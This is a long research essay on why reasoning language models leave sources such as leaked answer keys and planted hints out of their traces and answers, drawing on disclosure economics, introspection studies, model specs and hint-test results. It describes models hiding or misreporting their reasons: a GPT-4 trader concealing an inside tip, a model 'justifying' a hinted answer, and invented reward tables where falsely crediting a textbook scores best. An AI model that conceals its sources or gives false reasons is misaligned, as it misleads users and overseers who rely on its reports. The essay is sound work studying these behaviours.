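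In this example, a source is worth mentioning only if graders flag it less than 10% of the time. A small change in how graders behave, such as flagging a source 11% of the time instead of 9%, can therefore greatly change what the model discloses. Graders may also flag material that isn't sensitive. If they often mistook a toxicology textbook for forbidden material, the model would learn not to mention the textbook either.

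So far the example has assumed that the model always uses the source, but training can also affect whether it does. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and using the restricted source raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 80%.

| What the model does | For correct answers | For naming the source | From flags | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the restricted source | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
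| Uses it and says so | 0.80 | +0.10 | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| Uses it and says nothing | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The model gets the most reward for using the source without disclosing it, and using it openly gets no more reward than ignoring it. In this case, a rule that the developer wrote to keep restricted material out of answers would train the model to rely on that material without saying so.

The model doesn't need to know about the penalty or intend to conceal anything. During training, some answers that rely on the patient's record mention it, and others happen not to. Those that don't score better on average, so the algorithm makes answers like them more likely. Managers may also act without a plan. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, suggests that some may try to raise today's share price out of habit, because they have come to believe that people judge them by it, whatever the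 terms of their contracts.

A model that learned in this way to omit restricted sources might go on doing so for a long time, even if the developer later told graders to stop penalising mentions of them. Few of its attempts would still mention a restricted source, so the training algorithm would have few such answers to reward.

The argument depends on how often graders flag an acknowledgement, and the rates of 2% and 30% in the example are invented. Careful graders might flag details from a patient's record but accept a statement that the model consulted the record. If they flagged fewer than 10% of acknowledgements, the example would favour disclosure. Experiments that penalise particular outputs during training test the mechanism more directly than comparisons with companies do.

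### Where training differs from the theory

Bertomeu (2023), in *Managers' Choice of Disclosure Complexity*, points out that the models of Verrecchia and Dye both assume that managers care only about the share price, and therefore only about what investors believe. Both models also assume that a manager's private information determines which messages are possible but not what they cost.

Training doesn't fit the first assumption well, because reward differs from the user's belief. Investors who become suspicious of silence pay less for silent companies, which gives managers a reason to disclose. But users' suspicion of unsourced answers doesn't change the model's weights unless the developer collects their reactions and trains on them, so only the grader's suspicion can start unravelling in training. This makes the first view more plausible, since training may lack one of the main pressures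 against silence in financial markets.

The second assumption fails in the invented example, where mentioning a patient's record draws fifteen times as many flags as mentioning a textbook. The newer theory of random costs allows for this, because the cost can depend on the information. But Bertomeu and colleagues point out that if costs and news are related, they can't determine from their data how large the costs are, because several combinations of the two would fit the same forecasts. Researchers working on language models have an advantage because they can set the penalty for each kind of source and see what the trained model does.

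A more serious difference is that language models can make things up, whereas a manager in Verrecchia's and Dye's models can stay silent but can't lie. Verrecchia says researchers usually justify this assumption by pointing to the lawsuits and career damage that lying can bring, and that the assumption suits audited figures better than forecasts. Economists have separate theories for senders who can be vague but can't lie, and for senders who can say anything without penalty. In the second kind of theory, a manager who expects earnings of $1 a share may claim to expect $2. Readers can still learn something from such claims if their interests are close enough to the sender's.

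A language model is closer to the sender who can say anything, and in the invented example this makes the outcome worse. The model could use the patient's record but credit a textbook. It would then earn 0.80 for correct answers and 0.10 for naming a source, and lose only 0.02 to flags, for a total of 0.88, which is higher than any score in the table. If graders reward explanations without checking them, the first view implies that training should produce false accounts as well as silence. DeepSeek-R1's argument about dilute urine, which did not appear in its reasoning trace, would fit this prediction, although one case is weak evidence of the cause.

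The same reward could also lead models to credit sources they didn't use, even when nothing is sensitive. Naming a textbook adds 0.08 to the average score whether or not the model used it. GPT-5 mini credited the user's suggestion almost as often when the suggestion hadn't mattered as when it had, as one would expect under such a reward. So a high rate of disclosure for neutral sources might show only that graders favor answers that name sources.

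Managers can also gain from a reputation for candour. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2022), in *The Kind of Silence*, model managers who can report either all their news or only news that is good enough. Investors who believe a manager is being candid are less worried by silence, so they value the company more highly between announcements. Managers in this model can remain candid throughout if news arrives rarely enough. Otherwise, those who begin candidly later switch to selective reporting, and they switch sooner when news arrives more often.

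When graders score each answer separately, a candid answer to one question doesn't raise the model's score on the next, because the graders keep no record of how open the model has been. A developer could change this by scoring disclosure across many answers.

Gietzmann and Ostaszewski also assume that managers leave no evidence of the news they withheld. A developer can keep such evidence by logging every document and web page that enters the model's context. A grader who saw the logs would have much less reason to assume that a silent model had nothing to disclose. In Dye's model, when the chance that the manager has news rises from 75% to 99%, the disclosure threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.09.

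In the invented example, suppose the developer checks some answers for undisclosed use and subtracts 1 whenever it finds any. If it checks more than one answer in five, using the restricted source silently scores below the 0.60 for using it openly. Checking alone doesn't make the model open, because ignoring the source also scores 0.60. Lowering the flag rate for acknowledgements from 30% to 5% would raise the score for open use to 0.85, above the scores for silent use and for ignoring the source. The developer would need to both check answers and lower the flag rate, because falsely crediting a textbook would still score 0.88 if nobody checked.

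But logs can't show whether a document changed the answer, so the developer would still need a removal test. Zhou and colleagues use four extra answers per item, so checking one answer in five their way would mean generating about 80% more answers.

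## The view that omissions are by-products

A model could leave its sources out of an answer even if no grader had penalised it for naming one. The answer may be a summary of much longer reasoning, or the model may be unable to report what changed its answer. The tests may also misclassify honest reasoning as concealment. These three arguments are independent and lead to different predictions.

### An answer is a summary

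A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it gives a one-paragraph answer, so it has to leave out nearly everything. If graders prefer short answers that stick to the question, a model trained on their scores would drop its false starts, its checks and its remarks about where a suggestion came from. If it used a leaked answer key on an anatomy question, it would leave that out for the same reason it would leave out a textbook, because it can explain the anatomy without mentioning either source.

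Young found that hint-related words hardly ever appeared only in the answer, which fits this argument because a summary rarely contains anything missing from the original. This happened in 48 of the 10,506 answers that followed a misleading hint, compared with about 420 expected if mentions in the trace and the answer were unrelated. But a model that learned to keep its sources from the user would produce the same pattern, so these figures can't be used to choose between the two views.

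Young suspects that the omissions are an artefact of training rather than deliberate deception. On this hypothesis, rewarding only correct answers could teach a model to keep the hint in its trace, where it helps, and leave it out of the answer, where it might look suspicious. The part about looking suspicious belongs to the first view, because it affects a model's reward only if a grader reacts to it.

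Models also differ greatly in how often they leave hint-related words out of their answers. GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B used them in the trace but not the answer in only about a fifth of cases. Answer format may explain some of this difference, since a model that answers with a single letter has no room to acknowledge a hint.

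Models also omit information when they have no reason to hide it. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* examined cases in which a model kept its correct answer despite a misleading cue, which made up 67% to 76% of the total. Many models didn't mention the cue in these cases either. An explanation that leaves out a cue with no effect is still accurate, but the omission shows that models skip parts of a prompt for ordinary reasons.

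If the summary argument is right, models will omit equally relevant sources at equal rates, and will omit fewer sources of every kind when users ask for longer answers. A direct test would train two copies of a model identically, except that graders would favour short answers more strongly for one copy. No known study has done this.

### Influences a model may be unable to report

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the network passes the text so far through a series of layers, which produce long lists of numbers called activations and finally a probability for every possible next token. If the model writes in its trace that the key gives C as the answer, the network can use those words when it produces later tokens. But the key can also change the activations in a way that makes C more likely without the model mentioning the key. The model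 can then report the influence only if some other part of the network detects it.

The usual hint tests use clues that models can work out without written reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) measured how confidently models could do this for a range of clues, including three from Anthropic's earlier experiments: a piece of grading code, metadata containing the answer, and a professor's opinion. Every model tested could read the answer from each of these three in a single pass through the network with at least 99% confidence, so writing about such a clue would not help a model use it.

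To test whether models can report what happens in their activations, researchers plant an influence there. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations associated with a word and added them to Claude's activations during an unrelated conversation about whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. When the word was "ocean", the injected concept affected one reply in which the model denied detecting it: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

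*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, offers a reason such reports often fail. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. They then split the full pattern for a concept, such as soccer, into a part they could build from 16 of these word patterns and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the full pattern's variance.

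For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, and swapped the pattern for the sport it chose with the pattern for another as it did so. When they swapped only the small part, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder at the same strength. Even that 5% effect disappeared when they stopped the change from spreading back into the small part. Most of what the network represents about a concept therefore has almost no effect on what the model reports about it.

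The part the model can't report can still affect what it writes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the reportable part. Claude then named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers removed the reportable part altogether, Claude could hardly do multi-step reasoning, but it answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before. Following a leaked key takes little more than finding a fact in a passage, so one can infer that a model might do it without producing anything it could report, although the tasks in these experiments contained no hints.

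Models can report some influences on their decisions, however. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 invented decision-makers. Each decision-maker gave random weights to five features of the options, such as the ceiling height of a flat, and these weights never appeared in the training text. When asked how heavily they weighed each feature, the models reported weights that had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini with the weights they actually used, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Versions without this training could not guess the weights.

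With a correlation of 0.54, the reports accounted for less than a third of the variation in the real weights. After the researchers trained the models on 50 examples of correct reports, the correlations rose to about 0.75. Reports about preferences the models already had also improved, so part of the problem may be that developers seldom train models to describe their own decisions. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better even without such training.

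A model that fails to report information may still have access to it. Lindsey found that some older Claude models did better in versions trained not to refuse requests, which suggests reluctance rather than inability. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten places in a text and asked three small open-weight models to say where it was, or that there was none. The models located it in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. One group of network components influenced whether the models reported any change, and another helped determine which place they named. Resetting the first group could make a model answer "none" even though the second group still carried the location. If policy training affected components like the first group, a model could have the information and still deny it, as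 the first view would predict.

Lack of access also explains few of the omissions in visible answers. In Young's data, 7,056 answers followed a hint without using any hint-related words, but the trace used such words in 82% of these cases, so the model had already mentioned the hint when it wrote the answer. Inability better explains the cases in which neither the trace nor the answer mentioned the hint, about 12% of all answers that followed a hint.

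If the access argument is right, models will omit simple influences more often than complicated ones, regardless of how sensitive they are. Asking a model directly will also help little when the influence is missing from its trace.

### Honest reasoning that never names the hint

A trace might describe real reasoning and still fail a hint test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* examined this possibility with two small Llama models and Gemma-3-4B, using questions from the OpenbookQA, ARC-Easy and StrategyQA datasets. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in metadata, or black squares marking one of the options. In roughly 80% or more of the cases where the hint changed the answer, the trace didn't acknowledge the hint. Almost none of these traces acknowledged it when it was metadata or black squares.

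The researchers then checked whether the models had relied on the traces that failed. Replacing the whole trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in about 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares on ARC-Easy. The researchers also altered the weights to make the models forget one step of the reasoning at a time. With every hint and question set, forgetting at least one step changed Llama-3.2-3B's answer in more than half of the cases they could test. But forgetting a step changed Gemma's answer in none of the 83 cases with the professor's hint on StrategyQA.

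In a third test, the researchers gave each small model the question without the hint, but with the trace it had written when the hint was there. With the professor's hint, this made the hinted answer more likely for all three models, even though the trace did not acknowledge the professor. Part of the hint's influence had therefore passed through the written reasoning. With metadata, more of the influence generally bypassed the trace. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, changed its answer in only 1 of 659 metadata cases when three dots replaced its trace, so the trace seems to have had little effect on its answers in those cases.

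The paper's explanation is that a trace compresses a complicated computation and has to leave things out. As evidence, the researchers sampled many traces for each question and estimated how often at least one in 16 would acknowledge the hint. For Gemma with the professor's hint, the figure was close to 90%. This sounds better than it is. If a model acknowledged the hint at random in only 13% of its traces, the chance of finding at least one acknowledgement in 16 would be

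1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

A user normally gets one answer, not 16.

The other results are more persuasive, but they concern whether the reasoning is real, not whether the reader learns where the answer came from. An argument about anatomy can lead the model to answer C while the reader remains unaware that a leaked answer key prompted the argument. The paper itself accepts that hint tests are a useful measure of reporting.

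Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set a stricter standard, under which a faithful trace must also be complete. Someone who has read the trace should learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt, which they write as

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0,

where P is the prompt, C the trace and A the answer. A trace fails if a hint changes the answer but leaves the reasoning as it was. However, a model could invent an anatomical argument for the hinted answer and pass, because the argument alone would let a reader predict the answer. Even this standard can't replace checking whether the model named its source.

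METR used a looser standard, under which a trace passed if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in working it out. In 21,272 runs with clues that models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning, the researchers found only three that plausibly failed. This is encouraging for monitoring how models reason, but it is weaker evidence about disclosure, because a trace could pass while giving a false source for the information. One of METR's invented examples of a passing trace attributes part of the clue to a dream. When the standard required models to acknowledge the clue, they did not do so reliably, even with complex clues.

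If flawed tests produce the apparent concealment, much of it should disappear when researchers check whether the trace affected the answer. It should disappear equally for sensitive and harmless hints.

### Sincere accounts that are still slanted

People can also be wrong about their own decisions without lying. Plunkett and colleagues report that studies have found a correlation of at most about 0.80 between how heavily people say they weigh each factor in a decision and how heavily they actually weigh it. Self-serving bias and sense-making can lead managers to write sincere but slanted reports, and something similar may happen when a model follows a hint and then justifies its answer with anatomy. Lindsey notes that training data contain many examples of introspection, which models can imitate whether or not they have access to their own workings.

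The comparison with people fails in one important respect, because people can't reread the thoughts that led to a decision, while a model often has both the hint and its own reasoning trace in its context when it writes the answer. It is also unclear what sincerity would mean for a model, since sincerity depends on what the model believes.

Sense-making supports the by-product view better than self-serving bias does, because a person trying to explain an event has no particular reason to leave out embarrassing causes. Self-serving bias comes from wanting to look good, which is an incentive even when the person is unaware of it, and it should lead people to omit embarrassing influences most. Their accounts can therefore be both sincere and selective. A model might learn this slant by imitation, since people rarely write that they got an answer from a stolen answer key, and it would then disclose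 selectively before any policy training.

### Why omissions might still grow with sensitivity

Brevity explains why models leave out sources in general, but not why a model would omit a leaked answer key more often than a professor's opinion that had the same effect on its answers. A model's lack of access to its own computation doesn't explain this either, unless the network processes sensitive information differently.

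Defenders of the by-product view can reply that sensitive sources are often less relevant. A professor's opinion is some reason to believe an answer, whereas the theft of an answer key is irrelevant to a question about anatomy. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* similarly suggests that models may treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging, but not metadata or black squares. The models almost never acknowledged black squares, which are hardly sensitive, so sensitivity can't be the only cause of omission.

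But this reply works only if "relevant" means relevant to the subject. Someone deciding whether to trust the answer would probably care more about the stolen key than about anything else in the trace, and a model trained to tell readers what they need would mention it first. The reply therefore depends on graders rewarding answers more for staying on topic than for helping readers decide whether to trust them.

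Researchers could separate relevance from sensitivity by giving a model the same opinion from a professor, once in a published interview and once in a leaked private email. The opinion would be equally relevant in both cases. If it changed the model's answers equally often but the model credited the interview more often than the email, neither brevity nor lack of access would explain the difference.

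## The view that some withholding is proper

Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT in one conversation that she is pregnant, and in another asks it to write a message to her colleagues suggesting a different restaurant. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's latest rules the message should not mention the pregnancy. If the pregnancy affected which restaurant the message proposed, the model used a sensitive fact without disclosing it. Few people would want the model to act differently, though a researcher who only counted omissions would record a failure.

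Whether the omission is proper depends on who is reading. The woman already knows she is pregnant, so the model can tell her why it chose the restaurant, but her colleagues have no right to know. On the third view, she is entitled to have the model leave out the reason when it writes to them, but not to have it lie for her by saying that the old restaurant was fully booked.

Companies that build products on a model also have reasons to want it to withhold some information. A retailer might tell its assistant that it can offer discounts of up to 15%. That limit affects the assistant's answers about price, but if the assistant disclosed it, customers would ask for the full 15%.

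The third reason is safety. Someone who asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix needs their names, but not the quantities that would produce the most gas. The model may need to withhold its source too, if the source gives the quantities. Even a detailed explanation of a refusal can help someone reword the request until the model answers it.

In each case, silence protects someone, whether the woman, the retailer or a possible victim. It is harder to defend silence about the leaked answer key this way. The exam board may want the answers kept secret, but the model can admit it relied on a leaked key without revealing them.

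### What a company may black out

Company law has long balanced openness against confidentiality. A manufacturer doesn't have to tell its shareholders how a secret process works. US securities rules also let a company remove passages from an important contract before filing it, if the passages are not material to investors and are of a kind the company keeps confidential. But the company must mark each omission with brackets and state on the first page that it has left something out.

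In the example of the retailer's ladder, this standard would let the assistant withhold the name of the factory that made the hinge but require it to disclose the danger, which is material to anyone about to climb onto a roof.

The comparison has a weakness, because the regulator can ask the company for the full contract. A language model's nearest equivalent to the regulator is its developer, who can read the reasoning trace but also wrote many of the rules about what the model should leave out.

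### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, is organised around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model could meet that standard without listing everything that influenced its answer.

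Under the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should even use some information without disclosing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found several new pages on how to use what the model knows about a user. The model should adapt its answers to this information without revealing anything private, and where possible work it in silently or naturally. If training succeeds, the model will therefore also use harmless facts without mentioning them, such as that the user is a vegetarian.

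Mowshowitz considers the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025) tells the model to say so explicitly when it can't follow an instruction, with caveats for privileged information, and then to try to follow the rest. By default, the spec treats deliberately withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding as a form of lying.

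OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a change in September 2025 from the earlier style of refusal to "safe completion", in which the model gives as much help as it safely can. OpenAI expected this to make answers near the limits more helpful and transparent. In August 2026, it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, allows Claude to keep a company's instructions confidential and to decline to say which model a product runs on, but not to deny being Claude. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. It should not pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best work. The rule against lying covers white lies and false impressions that Claude deliberately creates through true statements or selective framing.

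So both developers let a model keep its reasons to itself, but neither wants it to invent false ones. Anthropic also asks in its constitution that Claude's reasoning reflect the real reasons for its behaviour, so a trace that cited anatomy to conceal that Claude had used a leaked answer key would break Anthropic's own rules. These documents describe the developers' aims, and OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version of its Model Spec that its models did not yet fully reflect it.

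### Half-truths

A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. *When It Comes to Half-Truths, No News Is Bad News* (Kinni, 2023) gives the example of a company that announces the loss of a major customer without mentioning that another is likely to leave. US securities law forbids this, but the law is hard to enforce because people disagree about what counts as a half-truth.

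A ban on half-truths could reduce disclosure, since a manager who has to tell everything or nothing may choose nothing. The accounting researchers Anne Beyer and Ronald Dye analysed this in a model where a manager has two pieces of information and wants investors to value the company as highly as possible. If half-truths are allowed, the manager can disclose both pieces, one or neither, but a ban removes the option of disclosing just one.

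They found that managers disclose more under the ban. Investors who see one piece of news no longer have to suspect that the manager is hiding another, so they react less sceptically. Moderately good news then becomes worth disclosing.

An invented example based on Dye's earlier model shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose a company's value is the sum of two items, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. The manager has a 75% chance of knowing each item's value, and knowing one doesn't affect the chance of knowing the other. If half-truths are allowed, the manager discloses any item they know to be worth more than ⅓, and investors value an undisclosed item at ⅓.

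If everyone obeys the ban, a manager who discloses only one item doesn't know the other, so investors value the missing item at its average of ½. The price of a company that discloses nothing must equal the average value of all such companies, which is about 0.61. Managers who know both items therefore disclose them if their combined value exceeds this price.

| What a manager who knows both items discloses | Half-truths allowed | Half-truths banned |
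|---|---|---|
| Both items | 44% | 81% |
| One item | 44% | 0% |
| Nothing | 11% | 19% |

The ban makes full disclosure nearly twice as common, though it also makes complete silence more common, as its critics would expect. Managers who know only one item also disclose it more often, in 89% of cases instead of 67%.

Beyer is reluctant to base policy recommendations on the analysis, partly because real investors may not be fully rational. The analysis is also hard to apply to language models, because a ban on half-truths only works if someone can catch them, and a grader who sees only the answer can't.

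Still, the analysis shows why it matters how a model withholds information. The retailer's assistant is silent if it won't discuss the ladder's safety, and it makes a marked redaction if it advises against the ladder, citing a report it may not share. It tells a half-truth if it says only that the ladder has non-slip feet and a high load rating, which may be true but misleads the customer about the hinge. A customer who hears this will probably stop asking, whereas one who gets no answer can still ask someone else.

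A model can also mislead by crediting only some of its sources. If it used a textbook and a leaked answer key, crediting only the textbook makes the answer look better supported than it is. It could instead credit the textbook and add that it also used a source it can't name.

Marked redaction, which wasn't an option for Beyer and Dye's manager, lets a sender withhold something without misleading the reader about whether anything is missing. But readers who know that the sender has information may assume the worst about it, as in unravelling. This is less of a problem if the sender also gives a reason for withholding that applies to good and bad news alike. For example, a company that always blacks out its suppliers' prices reveals little by doing so again.

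Beyer and Dye also studied a duty to update, which requires managers to correct an earlier statement when new information contradicts it. In their model, this duty increased later disclosure without reducing initial disclosure. An assistant that recommends the ladder and later reads the incident report is in a similar position. It should correct the recommendation even if the report is confidential.

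### The policy itself as a source

The text of the rules partly shapes a model's answers. In December 2024 OpenAI described a training method called deliberative alignment, which teaches reasoning models to work from written safety rules. A model first receives requests together with the relevant rules, and writes reasoning traces that apply the rules before it answers. A second model, which also has the rules, picks the best examples. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the examples, so that it learns to recall the rules when they are not in the prompt. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a grader with the rules scores the answers without access to the traces.

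In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sent an encoded request for untraceable ways to take payments for a pornographic website. The model decoded the request and went through the policy in its reasoning trace, but its visible answer said only that it couldn't comply, without naming the rule it had applied.

Claude is another example. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values in late 2025. The document wasn't in the system prompt, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that it had been used in training. In January 2026, Anthropic released the full constitution, which is more than ten times as long as the model's published system prompt. Until then, an unpublished text was helping to shape Claude's answers.

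Once training has built such a text into a model's weights, researchers can't test its effect by deleting it from the prompt. They would need to compare the model with a second one trained the same way but without the text. Almost nobody outside the developer can do that, so users depend on the model's explanation of why it refused.

### The reasons models give for refusing

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, looked at what models tell users. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, in categories ranging from violent crime to specialised advice. The models did not comply in 77% of cases, and another model, GPT-5.5, sorted these replies by the reason given. Its labels matched those of human coders for 72 of the 77 replies checked.

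About 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason, describing the request as harmful, improper or illegal. Another 23% gave no reason. Only 6% cited the model's own rules or guidelines, and in 1% the stated reason was that the model could not do what the user asked.

Individual models differ widely from these averages. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Two older Llama models also mostly gave none. Excluding these three models, about a tenth of refusals came without a reason, so unexplained refusals seem to come largely from older models.

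A safety filter blocked a separate 2% of requests, so the model never replied to them. Li and colleagues call this in some ways the barest refusal, but they left these cases out of the analysis.

All these models went through safety training, so policy probably had some part in most of the refusals. But if training has made a model refuse harmful requests in general, then the harm changes its answer, and the ethical reason it gives is accurate. The policy explains how the model came to respond to harm. Similarly, a person brought up not to steal will say that stealing is wrong, not that her parents told her so, and nobody accuses her of hiding her upbringing. Policy's part in the refusals therefore doesn't show that models hide its influence more than nine times out of ten.

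When a model gives an ethical reason for refusing, that reason is false if the model is responding to the wording of a rule. Suppose a rule forbids instructions for opening locks. One user asks how to open a type of lock that survives only in museums. The rule covers this request, although the answer could hardly hurt anyone. Another user asks how to trick a neighbour into handing over his spare key, which could do real harm but falls outside the rule. If the model refused the first request, saying the answer would be harmful, but helped with the second, its stated reason would not be what determined its answers.

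Li and colleagues did not run a comparison like this. All their requests were harmful, so an ethical reason was nearly always available and usually true. They also point out that many refusals mix ethical language with phrases that sound like policy, which makes some labels ambiguous. But they cite Pattison and colleagues, who found that models may decline to help people get around rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd. This suggests that the presence of a rule can be enough to trigger a refusal, although those were rules that users wanted to evade, not the developers' own.

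The results therefore can't settle whether a model that gives ethical reasons for withholding information is misreporting the cause. They also provide little evidence about commercial restrictions. If the retailer's assistant said it wouldn't discuss the hinge because doing so would be unethical, it would have no learned value that made this explanation true.

### Restrictions that users cannot see

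The main objection to the third view is that users can't contest a restriction they don't know about. Suppose a landlord's chatbot has instructions not to mention a scheme that helps tenants recover their deposits. A tenant might get accurate answers to everything she asks and never learn that the scheme exists. If the chatbot said it couldn't discuss deposits, she would at least know to ask elsewhere.

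OpenAI's 2025 rules allow for this. OpenAI promises transparency about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, but only in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages companies that build on its models to follow the same principle but doesn't require them to. OpenAI trusts that companies with overly restrictive rules will lose customers, and notes that anyone can use ChatGPT instead. But the tenant has no reason to switch if she doesn't know that anything is missing. OpenAI also says that the public version of its rules may not include every detail.

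Defenders of withholding can reply that a notice that something has been withheld may reveal what it is meant to protect. Suppose a user asks the assistant whether a colleague is pregnant. If the assistant says "I can't discuss that" only when the answer is yes, the refusal reveals the pregnancy, so it has to give the same reply about every colleague, pregnant or not. Similarly, a reader who is told that a poison recipe lacks its third ingredient learns how close the rest is to complete.

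This reply justifies vague notices better than it justifies giving no notice. The landlord's chatbot could tell every tenant at the start that its instructions limit what it can say about tenancy law, and that independent advice is available. Such a notice reveals nothing about any one tenant. It is less useful than a specific notice because a tenant can't tell whether the limits affected the answer she got, much as Dye's investors can't tell whether a silent manager has any news.

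A developer could partly make up for this by publishing the kinds of information its models may withhold and letting an outside auditor check individual cases against the logs. Users could then object to a rule without seeing the private facts behind each use of it. The reply is also much weaker when the notice would reveal only the restriction itself, as with the landlord's instructions and much political censorship.

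## Do models omit sensitive influences more often than harmless ones?

On the first view, a model should omit a leaked answer key more often than a professor's opinion that changed just as many answers, whereas a model that omitted influences only to be brief would omit both equally often. No known study has made exactly this comparison. Several come close, but their results at first seem to contradict each other.

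The best-known early experiment didn't include a harmless influence for comparison. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 play a stock trader at a simulated company. The model received an inside tip about a profitable trade and acted on it, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It then consistently hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. The experiment can't show that the model hid the tip because using it was illegal, since a model acting on a lawful tip might also have given its manager a conventional reason, such as market conditions.

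### The 2025 hint tests and the dispute over them

Hint tests let researchers compare how often a model discloses harmless and improper influences, because they can attach a harmless hint to a question and then replace it with an improper one. This comparison is possible even though hint tests may be a poor measure of whether a trace is real reasoning, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues. The case of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the planted metadata comes from a hint test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic. When Claude used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its trace 25% of the time, averaged over six kinds of hint, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

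Of the two models, only R1 mentioned improper hints less often than other hints. When prompts told the model, for example, that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, R1 mentioned the hint in 19% of cases and Claude in 41%. Claude's rate was well above its average, which is the opposite of what the first view predicts. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions either, because traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than traces that mentioned it.

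The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often argued instead that the wrong answer was right. The reward was for choosing the hinted answer, so models don't seem to need a penalty for disclosure to leave out the hint almost every time. This supports the by-product view, although one of the hints was leaked grading code, which is not a harmless influence.

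Anthropic soon began to doubt that these tests worked on newer models. Its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 said the model used such hints much less than earlier models and in some settings "essentially not at all". In reports on two later models that year, Anthropic described the tests as uninformative or unworkable. After an Anthropic researcher pointed out that the company's statements were mistaken, Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tested ten Claude models and twenty others. All thirty still followed some wrong hints, and Claude Fable 5 did so more often than any other Claude model.

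The newer models make selective disclosure harder to measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever followed a harmless hint, a user's wrong suggestion, but it often followed an improper one, leaked grading code. This leaves few harmless cases for comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them, whereas GPT-5 had been fairly open. But outsiders see only summaries of these models' reasoning, so a change in how OpenAI produces the summaries could account for some of the difference.

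Redwood Research also found that all thirty models were more likely to disclose a hint when it was wrong than when it was right. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 points after the researchers dropped questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without the hint. A likely reason is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own reasoning, so the model has to address the conflict in writing. A right hint may only lead the model to a sound argument, which it can then present without mentioning the hint.

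An automated research system ran these experiments to a human's designs, and the human author estimated about an 85% chance that all the basic conclusions are accurate. R1 followed wrong hints far less often than in Anthropic's 2025 study and disclosed them much more often. When Redwood Research had an older model, Claude 3 Opus, judge the same traces, R1's disclosure rate fell close to the one Anthropic had published. The choice of judge may therefore partly explain R1's 19% disclosure rate for improper hints, which is the only figure from the 2025 study that fits the first view.

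The complexity of a hint also matters. Dhoot tested 11 models from six families and found that they followed simple hints without saying so at well above the baseline rate, but followed hints that required computation at close to the baseline rate. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the answer was A and then wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." The gap between simple and complex hints supports the argument that models often leave out influences they can use without written reasoning. It doesn't explain any difference between a leaked answer key and a professor's opinion, since both just name an option.

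### Sources that appear in the trace but not in the answer

Most hint tests examine the trace, but Young also searched the visible answers for hint-related words. The 12 open-weight models answered 498 questions, each with six kinds of misleading hint, and followed a hint 10,506 times.

| | Hint words in the answer | No hint words in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Hint words in the trace** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
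| **No hint words in the trace** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The share of cases in which the hint appeared only in the trace varied widely with the kind of hint.

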